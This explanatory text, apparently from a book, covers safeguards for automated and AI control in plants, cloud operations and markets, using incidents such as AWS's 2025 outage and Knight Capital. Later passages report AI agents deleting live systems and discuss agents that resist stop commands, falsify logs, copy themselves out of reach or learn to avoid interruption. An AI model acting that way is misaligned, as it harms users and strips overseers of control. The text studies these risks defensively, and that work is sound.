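The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

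```
learning controller ----+
                        +--> switch --> plant
simple safe controller -+      ^          |
                               +- sensors-+
```

The learning controller normally runs the plant while the switch monitors the sensors. When the plant comes too close to a limit, the switch hands control to the simple controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that only the switch and the simple controller need a safety guarantee. The simple controller can be less capable than the learning controller, and may waste energy or make less product, as long as it keeps the plant safe.

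The switch has to act before the plant reaches the real limit, because the simple controller needs time to work:

switching point = real limit − fastest possible rise × (time between checks + time the simple controller needs)

Suppose the air in a data centre must stay below 30 °C and can warm by at most half a degree a minute. If the switch checks every minute and the simple controller needs five minutes to stop the rise, the margin is 0.5 × 6 = 3 degrees, and the switch should act at 27 °C. Engineers can work this out without knowing how the learning controller decides, but they need to know the fastest it could let the air warm. A wider margin is safer but gives up more of the learning controller's savings.

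Limits on actions are easier to guarantee than limits on results. A programmer can prevent a controller from requesting water colder than 6 °C, but can only predict whether a room will still be below 25 °C in an hour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in two commercial buildings that added a pessimistic margin to each prediction. If no action looked safe, the building's existing controller took over again.

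Data-centre cooling was an early large-scale use of AI in industrial control. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators, who found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced a version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions with low confidence and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, control passed smoothly to fixed rules, and operators could switch the AI off at any time.

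Gamble and Gao reported that the energy savings grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months, even though DeepMind had confined the system to a narrow range of settings. These are the company's own figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also expresses doubt that the controller learned by trial and error, and suggests that it may have relied on prediction alone. This affects claims about the technology but not the safeguards, which would work the same way with either kind of controller.

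Equinix now uses a similar arrangement at several data centres. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez (2026) describes how a learning model proposes small changes to the airflow and a gateway blocks any that would take the building outside safe limits. The gateway also sends each rejection back to the model so that it won't propose similar changes again. The model can learn from these rejections to avoid all dangerous changes only if the gateway's limits cover all of them.

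Learning controllers are now also used in process plants, where the idea of protection layers developed. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling a unit that removes acidic gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and operators intervened manually far less often. Yokogawa, Equinix and DeepMind did not report how often their safeguards had to act, which an analyst would need to know to judge the safeguards as protection layers.

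Other companies keep the operator in charge. In November 2026, Evonik described a system, used at its plants in Marl and Antwerp, that only recommends settings. Steam use per unit of product still fell by about 6% in the first applications.

Honeywell is moving in the other direction, with AI agents that respond to abnormal situations for the operator. It has demonstrated them at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Responding to abnormal situations is the job of the alarm-and-operator layer. If the same AI also ran the process, a plant could not count its response as a separate layer, just as it cannot count an operator's response to the operator's own mistake. Honeywell also expects the system to help less experienced people run plants. They would get little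 practice at responding to alarms, so the plant would need more drills before it could credit them with a failure probability of 0.1.

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that an AI system may optimise a plant but must not be its own protection layer. It should not be able to change trip settings, suppress alarms or bypass a safeguard. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, worries less about one bad command than about many small, plausible ones that gradually use up the plant's safety margin. A fixed trip would still work, because it responds to the pressure in the vessel, whatever caused it.

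### Where the analogy with AI strains

Engineers list a plant's hazards in advance by going through it pipe by pipe and asking what would happen if the flow were too high or too low. They then do a calculation for each accident they find, so the calculations leave out any accident they miss. An AI agent with access to email and a command line can cause harm in more ways than anyone could list.

Fixed limits also only work when there is something to measure. They suit cooling because a few temperatures show the danger, but no sensor measures how much harm an email will do. A company can still cap an agent's spending and file deletions and restrict which machines it can reach. Koelemij observes that most safeguards for AI try to make the system behave well, and that few resemble the chemical engineer's first choice, which is to remove the hazard.

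Software layers are less likely than valves to fail independently, because identical copies of a program contain the same faults, while identical valves wear out at different times. *GURU* names different designs as the established defence against shared faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that such faults are common in learned components, and AI monitors built on similar models may miss the same problems.

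Unlike a stuck valve, an agent may also try a different command after a refusal. If Anthropic's classifier had an independent 89% chance of blocking each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.30). The real figure could be lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of a command will often block the next.

The biggest numerical difference between the two cases is how often the layers have to work. The reactor's pump fails once in ten years, so a few moderately reliable layers make a burst vessel very rare. The programmer in the earlier example saw one dangerous command every ten working days. A company with 1,000 such programmers would face 100 a day, and a classifier that misses 11% would let 11 through. Another independent layer with a PFD of 0.1 would still let through about one a day. To do much better, the company would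 have to limit how much damage a single command can do.

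## How cloud operators limit the damage of automated changes

Companies that rent out computing power over the internet on a large scale limit the damage a single change can do because no person could approve every change. In *How we went from being astronauts to being mission control*, Nolan recalls that engineers used to configure servers by hand and decide which ones shared the incoming traffic. Software now does this work, starting and stopping servers as demand changes and routing traffic around broken ones, while engineers look after the software.

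According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), services such as DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, maintain hundreds of thousands of address records, which tell other computers where to connect. Software updates these records frequently. A person who spent ten seconds approving one update to each of 100,000 records would need eleven and a half days without sleep. A network failure can also spread within seconds, while people take minutes to hours to investigate and repair it, according to Malik's *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026).

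*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. But operators can't stop making changes, because changes also repair faults and close security holes.

### What replaces approval

Cloud operators limit the damage of automated changes mainly through *staged rollout*, in which software applies a change to a small part of the system and extends it only if measurements stay normal. A company with 1,000 servers might install a new version on ten of them, then on 100, then on the rest. Engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.

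The software compares the ten changed servers with ten unchanged ones that handle the same kind of traffic at the same time. Suppose each group handles 10,000 requests in an hour, of which about ten normally fail. If 50 fail in the changed group and ten in the other, the new version is probably the cause, and the software stops the rollout. The trial has caused 40 extra failures, whereas a full release would have caused 4,000. If 50 fail in both groups, something else is the cause. Comparing the changed servers with yesterday's figures would not distinguish these two cases.

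A trial can miss small faults. Thirteen failures against ten could easily be chance, so the software needs a larger group or a longer trial to detect a difference of that size. A trial also misses faults that appear only after days of running or only when every server has the new version.

When a trial fails, the software can perform a *rollback*, which returns the system to its earlier version or settings. Malik describes software that copies a network device's settings before changing them, checks the device afterwards and restores the copy if the check fails. Rollback can't recall a sent message or recover data that nobody copied, and it can itself cause harm.

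A *rate limit* caps how much software may change in a given time, so that people have time to notice a fault. Malik's system limits how often software may act and how many devices it may affect at once. Before an action, it also checks which customers a failure would affect and whether enough spare equipment is available. If the possible damage is too large, it blocks the action and refers it to a person.

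Cloud companies also divide their data centres into regions that can run separately. In June 2019, routine maintenance at one Google site switched off the software that controlled the network. Nolan recounts that a configuration error extended the shutdown to the whole region. Customers in several parts of the Americas lost data traffic to congestion for up to four hours and 25 minutes, but Google Cloud reported no such congestion in Europe or Asia. Nolan recommends giving each region its own control software where possible.

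Within a region, a fault in one service can spread to others that depend on it. For example, if a shop's recommendation service stops responding, requests from the shop's main page pile up until the page fails too. A software *circuit breaker* counts failed calls to the service and blocks further calls once the failures pass a set number. The page then loads without recommendations. After a pause, the breaker lets a test call through and reconnects the service if the call succeeds.

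### Error budgets

These safeguards limit the harm from one change, but a team must also decide how much failure it will accept from all its changes together. Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* reports that Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability engineering group, considered 100% the wrong reliability target for almost everything, because each further gain costs far more than the last. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the aim as making a service reliable enough, but no more reliable than it needs to be.

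An *error budget* is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target permits. A service with a target of 99.9% uptime may be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days.

| Availability target | Complete failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

An availability target of 99.99% allows about 4.3 minutes of downtime a month, less than the five minutes that chemical plants allow an operator to diagnose one clear alarm. A company with such a target has to rely on automatic protection for most faults.

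Teams often count failed requests instead of minutes. Thurgood's model policy, written for an imaginary game service, allows 1,000 failures in a million requests over four weeks. If the service exceeds that, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. Suppose 900 requests fail on 1 March and 300 on 10 March. The total is then 1,200, so the team halts new releases. On 29 March, the first 900 failures drop out of the four-week window and releases can resume.

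Under the policy, people agree on the target and the consequence of missing it before anyone is under pressure to release something. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. Thurgood stresses that the freeze is not a punishment, and Google Cloud (2018) describes it as a last resort.

An error budget can't prevent the first bad release, because it reacts only to failures that have already happened. It also covers only failures that the team counts. A release that exposed customers' private data while answering every request would use none of the budget.

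### Google's outage of April 2016

On 11 April 2016, a trial stage at Google detected a dangerous change, but the rollout continued and caused an outage. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016) traces the outage to a routine task, in which engineers removed an unused block of internet addresses from the network's settings at 14:50 Pacific time. The removal had reached one configuration file but not yet a second when the management software detected the mismatch. The software should have kept the old settings, but a bug caused it to remove every address block belonging to Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual servers, and begin distributing the result.

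The software first tried the new settings at a single site, and the trial correctly showed that they were unsafe. A second bug kept this result from reaching the system that ran the rollout, which continued as if the trial had succeeded. If the rollout had required an explicit pass before each stage, it would have stopped when no pass arrived.

The gradual rollout could still have exposed the fault, but rerouting masked it. Each site that received the settings stopped announcing to the rest of the internet that it could deliver traffic to Compute Engine. Traffic moved to the remaining sites, as the designers had intended. Customers could still connect, though more slowly, but the service was losing its spare capacity. Bainbridge described this kind of camouflage in process plants.

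At 18:14, a private-network service in East Asia that relied on fewer sites stopped working. Engineers investigated what looked like a local fault. They had not found the cause 53 minutes later, when the last site received the settings. By 19:09, more than 95% of incoming traffic was failing.

Dozens of alerts now showed that the problem was widespread. The engineers reversed the most recent network changes before they knew what was wrong, and service returned at 19:27. The 18-minute outage would have used about 42% of the monthly error budget for a 99.9% availability target. The engineers then froze all changes to the network and worked in shifts overnight, and by 07:00 they were confident they had found the bug. Reversing the changes before diagnosing the problem saved hours, but it worked because they had recent changes to suspect and earlier settings they knew were good.

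Google decided to compare the announced addresses before and after each change and to watch for lost capacity even when the service appeared healthy.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS faced a harder problem, because its own automation had damaged the DynamoDB address records it was supposed to maintain in northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region. One program, the planner, regularly produces a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three updaters, each in a separate group of data centres, apply the latest plan independently, so that updates continue if one fails.

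One updater became unusually slow while another worked at normal speed. The table follows AWS's account, with invented plan numbers:

| Slow updater | Fast updater | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than the last one, then gets delayed | | 99 |
| Still retrying | Applies plan 150 | 150 |
| Applies plan 100 | Starts deleting very old plans | 100 |
| | Deletes plan 100 | None: the record is empty |

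The slow updater checked the age of its plan only once, at the start, and the check was out of date by the time it acted. Human approval can also become outdated if the situation changes before the action. Deleting the plan removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in a state that none of the updaters could repair. AWS had installed three updaters for resilience, but their interaction caused the outage, much as the software managing the duplicate controls caused the trouble on NASA's experimental aircraft.

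People then had to take over (times are Pacific):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The record becomes empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the address records as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes bring key internal tools back |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting parts of the server-management system |
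| 5:28 AM | The server-management system recovers |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover in the load balancers |
| 1:50 PM | Customers can launch new virtual servers normally |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

The engineers found the source in 50 minutes and restored the records 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. By then, the outage had also disrupted the system that manages the virtual servers AWS rents out. This system keeps a "lease" on each of the many physical servers they run on and renews it through regular checks. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the outage.

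When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to restore all the leases. There were so many that each attempt timed out before it finished and the system queued another, so it made no progress. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines to clear their queues. The system recovered 74 minutes later.

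The recovery created a third problem. New virtual servers were starting before their network settings arrived, because those settings had their own backlog. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, run health checks to find broken machines. These checks now alternated between failing and passing, even for healthy equipment, so automatic failover took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to turn off automatic failover to restore that capacity.

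Two other safeguards fell short. For about an hour and a half, customers of Amazon's data-warehouse service, Redshift, could not use one common type of login in any region of the world, because the service relied on a system in Virginia. AWS's support site had moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. The system instead returned invalid data, which did not trigger the bypass, and customers could not open support cases.

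AWS switched off the planner and the updaters worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also announced a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during failover, limits on incoming work based on queue length, and new tests of the server-management system's recovery. Gergely points out in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that AWS did not explain why one updater slowed down or whether the same race condition had occurred before.

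A long-run average can hide such an outage. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant's figures of 99.84% availability over the preceding year and 99.95% over five years, so the service would miss a 99.9% target for the year but meet it over the five years. The figures correspond to about 14 hours of downtime in the year and 22 hours in the five years, so this outage probably accounted for more than half of the five-year total.

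### When overload outlasts its cause

The server-management system's collapse fits a pattern that researchers call *metastable failure*, in which overload continues after its original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a store of recent answers that handles nine requests in ten, lets the service accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Most get no answer, so the cache has few new answers to store, and the database can stay overloaded after the cache is working again.

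In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a simpler case, in which a server could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. A client that got no answer within five seconds retried, up to five times. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it still had not recovered when the simulation ended 30 minutes later.

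A queue of 150 requests takes about 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has timed out and sent another. Five new requests a second, each sent up to six times, can produce a load of 30 a second, which is three times what the server can handle and keeps the queue full. A queue of 35 clears in about 3.5 seconds, so the server rejects more requests but usually answers the ones it accepts while the client is still waiting. An engineer who responded to the rejections by lengthening the queue would make a collapse more likely, just as the planner in the Braess network lengthened journeys by adding a road.

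Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade were metastable. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and the outages most often lasted four to ten hours. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, as they did at AWS in 2025. Because the researchers relied on published reports, their sample leans towards severe outages and can't show how common milder ones are.

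*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) argues that engineers should treat the loop that sustains the overload, rather than the trigger, as the root cause of a metastable failure, because many different triggers can start the loop. Brooker (2021) agrees. The paper calls protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. Isaacs and colleagues built a mathematical model that can identify risky settings in seconds, but they still recommend confirming its predictions with stress tests on the real system. A trial on ten servers out of 1,000 is unlikely to reveal the danger, because it doesn't reproduce an overload of the whole service.

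### AI agents in operations

In 2025 and 2026, cloud operators reported giving AI agents some of the work of diagnosing and repairing faults. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person, in minutes instead of hours. The agents took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers.

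The agents earn this authority separately for each type of incident. An agent may begin by only suggesting repairs, then carry them out with approval, and later act alone if its record is good. If it fails too often on one type, a circuit breaker automatically reduces its authority for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. The agents pass unfamiliar incidents to people.

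Meta gives its agent less authority. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates faults but leaves every repair decision to people. When engineers used it, the time from detection to repair was about 52% shorter (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). Among teams that had not added their own diagnostic knowledge to the system, the reduction was only 0% to 10%. The comparison is observational, so differences in staffing or in the incidents may explain part of the reduction.

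Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored, but in only 25% of those that involved experiments and their rollout. It gave a useful direction in 60% of all scored cases. That can save engineers a lot of searching, but an agent that acted on its own diagnoses would often repair the wrong thing. Meta also had to stop Diviner from treating a failed query as evidence that nothing was wrong. This mistake is easy to make during an outage, when monitoring tools may be failing too.

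These results come from the companies that built the agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found that every report from production use came from the agents' developers and that none had been independently replicated. It does cite a controlled test on a live mobile network, in which access to tools raised the agents' average repair rate from 10.9% to 61.1% over 900 experiments.

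Agents have also contributed to outages, though companies dispute how much. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report about Amazon's programming agent, Kiro. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system, and it deleted and recreated the environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and no second person had to approve the change.

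Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual work. It said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and that it had since begun requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", although GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* notes that, according to the newspaper, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident.

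The two accounts of the December incident can both be true. When permissions are too broad, a limit is missing, whoever uses them. But few engineers would delete a live system to fix a fault in it, so permissions that are too broad for an agent may do no harm when a person has them.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour disruption that kept shoppers from checking out. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company said its systems had let a user's error spread too far in that incident. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes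 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* also reports Amazon's statement that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026), an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. It is less clear who or what was to blame.

AI can also lengthen a recovery. Reed's *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* describes engineers who asked an AI system to copy a small feature from a service in another programming language to one written in Go. They knew little Go, so they could hardly review the result, and they had not asked for tests. The new code caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the outage two to three times as long, but concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. The case came from a group of incident specialists who share such stories,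 so it doesn't show how often this happens. Reed asks engineers to tell whoever is coordinating the response when they use AI, so that the coordinator can look for someone who knows the language.

### What people still do

People still decide how much failure is acceptable and how much a program may change before it must stop. AWS's planned cap on load balancers, for example, has to be low enough to limit the damage from a false alarm but high enough to let the software remove broken machines. Engineers can test a proposed number, but the choice also depends on whether the company would rather risk removing healthy machines or leaving broken ones in service.

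Operators also diagnose failures that the automation wasn't built to handle. On 24 December 2012, AWS customers could create new load balancers but got errors when they tried to manage existing ones. Nolan recounts that engineers took more than four hours to notice that running load balancers worked until their settings or size changed. The engineers then switched off the software that resized them and found that data describing the load balancers was missing. Full recovery took about 24 hours because they had to restore the data and merge in every change made since the loss. Nolan concludes that operators need to understand both the service and the software that controls it, and that companies should set aside time for them to stay familiar with the underlying work.

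Operators need working tools as well as knowledge to restore service. Nolan wants control software that people can easily observe and override, and warns that companies tend to neglect testing what happens when it fails. Some of AWS's repair tools were unavailable for the first 87 minutes of its October 2025 incident. A company can check which repair tools depend on a central service by cutting off that service in a test environment during a drill.

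## Stopping a system, and interventions that make things worse

Operators who can't find a fault, or can't repair it in time, may still be able to stop the system. A stop button helps only if the system has a safe state to go to, the command reaches every part that could do harm, and stopping does less harm than continuing.

A pump that fills a tank usually meets these conditions. When someone cuts the power, the motor stops within seconds and the tank stays about as full as it was. But if the same pump circulates cooling water through a chemical reactor, stopping it can cause an accident.

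An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely until it lands, so the crew can switch off the autopilot but has to keep flying. During takeoff, the crew can brake and stop on the runway up to a speed called V1. Above that speed, too little runway is left, and the crew normally has to take off even if an engine has failed.

Switching off a service may be easy, but it harms the people who depend on it. After Amazon's engineers restored the DynamoDB address records in October 2025, customers still could not launch new virtual servers normally for more than eleven hours.

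### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Engineers can look for harmful stops before an accident happens by using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method based on Nancy Leveson's accident model. They draw the system as a set of control loops, like the thermostat's, and ask how each command could lead to harm. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four ways a command can do so and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The last column of the table applies them to a command that stops an AI agent.

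| The command is | Automatic brakes | Stopping an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The brakes stay off during landing | Nobody stops an agent that is deleting files |
| Given when harmful | The brakes come on during takeoff | Someone stops an agent halfway through moving a database |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The brakes come on too late after touchdown | Staff stop the agent after it has sent the data |
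| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed | Staff restart the agent before they have found the cause |

The handbook calls these four categories provably complete. A command is either missing or given, and a given command can be wrong in its content, timing or duration. Commands that are too weak, or that act in the wrong direction, belong in the second row. Analysts can still overlook a situation in which a command is harmful, so the handbook requires them to state the circumstances each time. For example, an analyst would write "someone stops the agent while it is halfway through moving a database", because "someone stops the agent" does not describe a danger by itself.

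### Applying the method to AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to list reasons a person might fail to stop an AI system. An AI system with goals of its own might obey only the commands that don't interfere with them, or claim that the person giving a command is an impostor. It might also refuse because it recognises, correctly, that obeying would be dangerous. A company may know that it should switch a system off but be unwilling to, because its revenue or an essential service depends on the system. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid, because AI systems can act much faster than people. Their list covers a simple loop with human controllers and leaves out groups of interacting agents.

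In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined the more specific case of a coding agent inside an AI company. They reconstructed a generic company from AI developers' published documents. In one of their scenarios, the command to end the agent works but comes too late. Staff may have recognised the danger but waited for an internal decision, or the warning may have sat in a queue. According to the published documents, monitoring reviewed an agent's work after the session had ended, with a delay of about 30 minutes, so a stop command based on that review couldn't affect a 20-minute session.

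The published safety frameworks also mentioned a power to pause or restrict the use of AI without saying who held it. They named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these powers internally, but outsiders can't check.

Unlike a pump, an AI agent may also interfere with the people and systems that supervise it. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on Leveson's book of the same name, gives false logs and self-replication as examples. If an agent has copied itself to a computer that its operators don't know about, their stop command won't reach that copy.

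### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff tried to repair a faulty system while it was still trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

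In July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on seven of its eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

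When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The staff looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also held Power Peg, so new orders now activated it there too.

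Google's engineers had ended their 2016 outage in a similar way, by undoing recent changes before they understood the fault, but they returned to settings that had worked earlier that day. A rollback doesn't restore the conditions in which the old software was safe. Knight's old software had been safe only because no order used the old setting, and by the time Knight rolled back, orders that used it were arriving.

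In STPA's terms, Knight failed to give a needed command (disconnect from the market) and gave a harmful one (remove the new code). Disconnecting would have prevented further trades, though it wouldn't have reversed earlier ones, and Knight could have done it before finding the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working automatic limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop an order.

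Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October because one of its systems traded on test data. It corrected that system but didn't consider broadly whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the 2012 case (SEC, 2013).

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges can halt trading across a whole market without waiting for a person to decide that prices have fallen too far. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, the American industry adopted these halts in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day.

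The current thresholds depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes them:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

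*Critical Market Crashes* explains that a halt gives brokers time to contact their clients, get new instructions and collect additional margin, the money that clients deposit as security. Most exchanges still accept and cancel orders during a halt, but they hold the orders in a queue and match them in an auction when trading resumes, so the first price doesn't depend on who reacts fastest.

The market reached the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, once a second after it opened. The halts didn't reach every market at the same moment. The futures exchange CME learned of each one on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began.

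Regular tests had already exposed another problem, which exchanges might otherwise have discovered during a crash. While preparing a test in 2019, they found that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a full-day halt. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020 and tested it that September.

The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges, the industry's regulator FINRA and advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but they might have done so anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. It found that prices swung more just after reopening and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but that the halts also increased trading and encouraged people to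 buy the stocks that had fallen most. It concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market.

### When people anticipate the stop

The parts of a complex adaptive system respond to intervention, and traders can respond to a halt before it happens. Suppose a fund has to sell shares today and would normally spread the sales over the afternoon. The index is down 6%, and the fund's managers know that the market will close for 15 minutes if the fall reaches 7%, so they sell everything now. If other funds do the same, the fall reaches 7% sooner, or on a day when it otherwise wouldn't have.

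A rule that halts trading when prices reach a set threshold can draw prices toward that threshold, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market with and without such a rule. With the rule, prices became much more volatile as the market approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of real trading data supported the model.

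WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, found that in March 2020 traders instead tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. WFE's members run the halts, so they have an interest in this result. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little regular trading beforehand in which a magnet effect could show.

China's experience was worse. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the trading halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment, and contributed to volatility and speculation. Individual investors dominate the Chinese market, so its response may not predict how American institutions would behave. But a safeguard copied from one system can have a different effect in another.

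Publishing a threshold in advance lets people prepare and prevents arguments during a crisis, but it also lets them act before the threshold takes effect. Similarly, under an error budget, a team that expects a freeze on new releases next week has a reason to rush its release out this week, when the service is already unreliable.

### What a learning agent learns from being stopped

A program that learns by trial and error may also adapt to interruptions. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns to collect as much as possible. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and people then shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it receives nothing.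 These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

Nobody intended the robot to learn that. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable its stop button, or to seek interruptions if they brought high reward. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns. Such an agent should come to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again.

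Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the long-term value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the agent *actually takes*

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, carrying boxes forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and sorting them forever is worth 6. Going outside earns no reward itself but lets the robot carry boxes from the next step, so Q-learning values it at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot goes outside because 9 is more than 6.

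Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns. If people interrupt half of the robot's outdoor steps, the value *W* of being outside satisfies

*W* = ½(1 + 0.9*W*) + ½(0 + 0.9 × 6)

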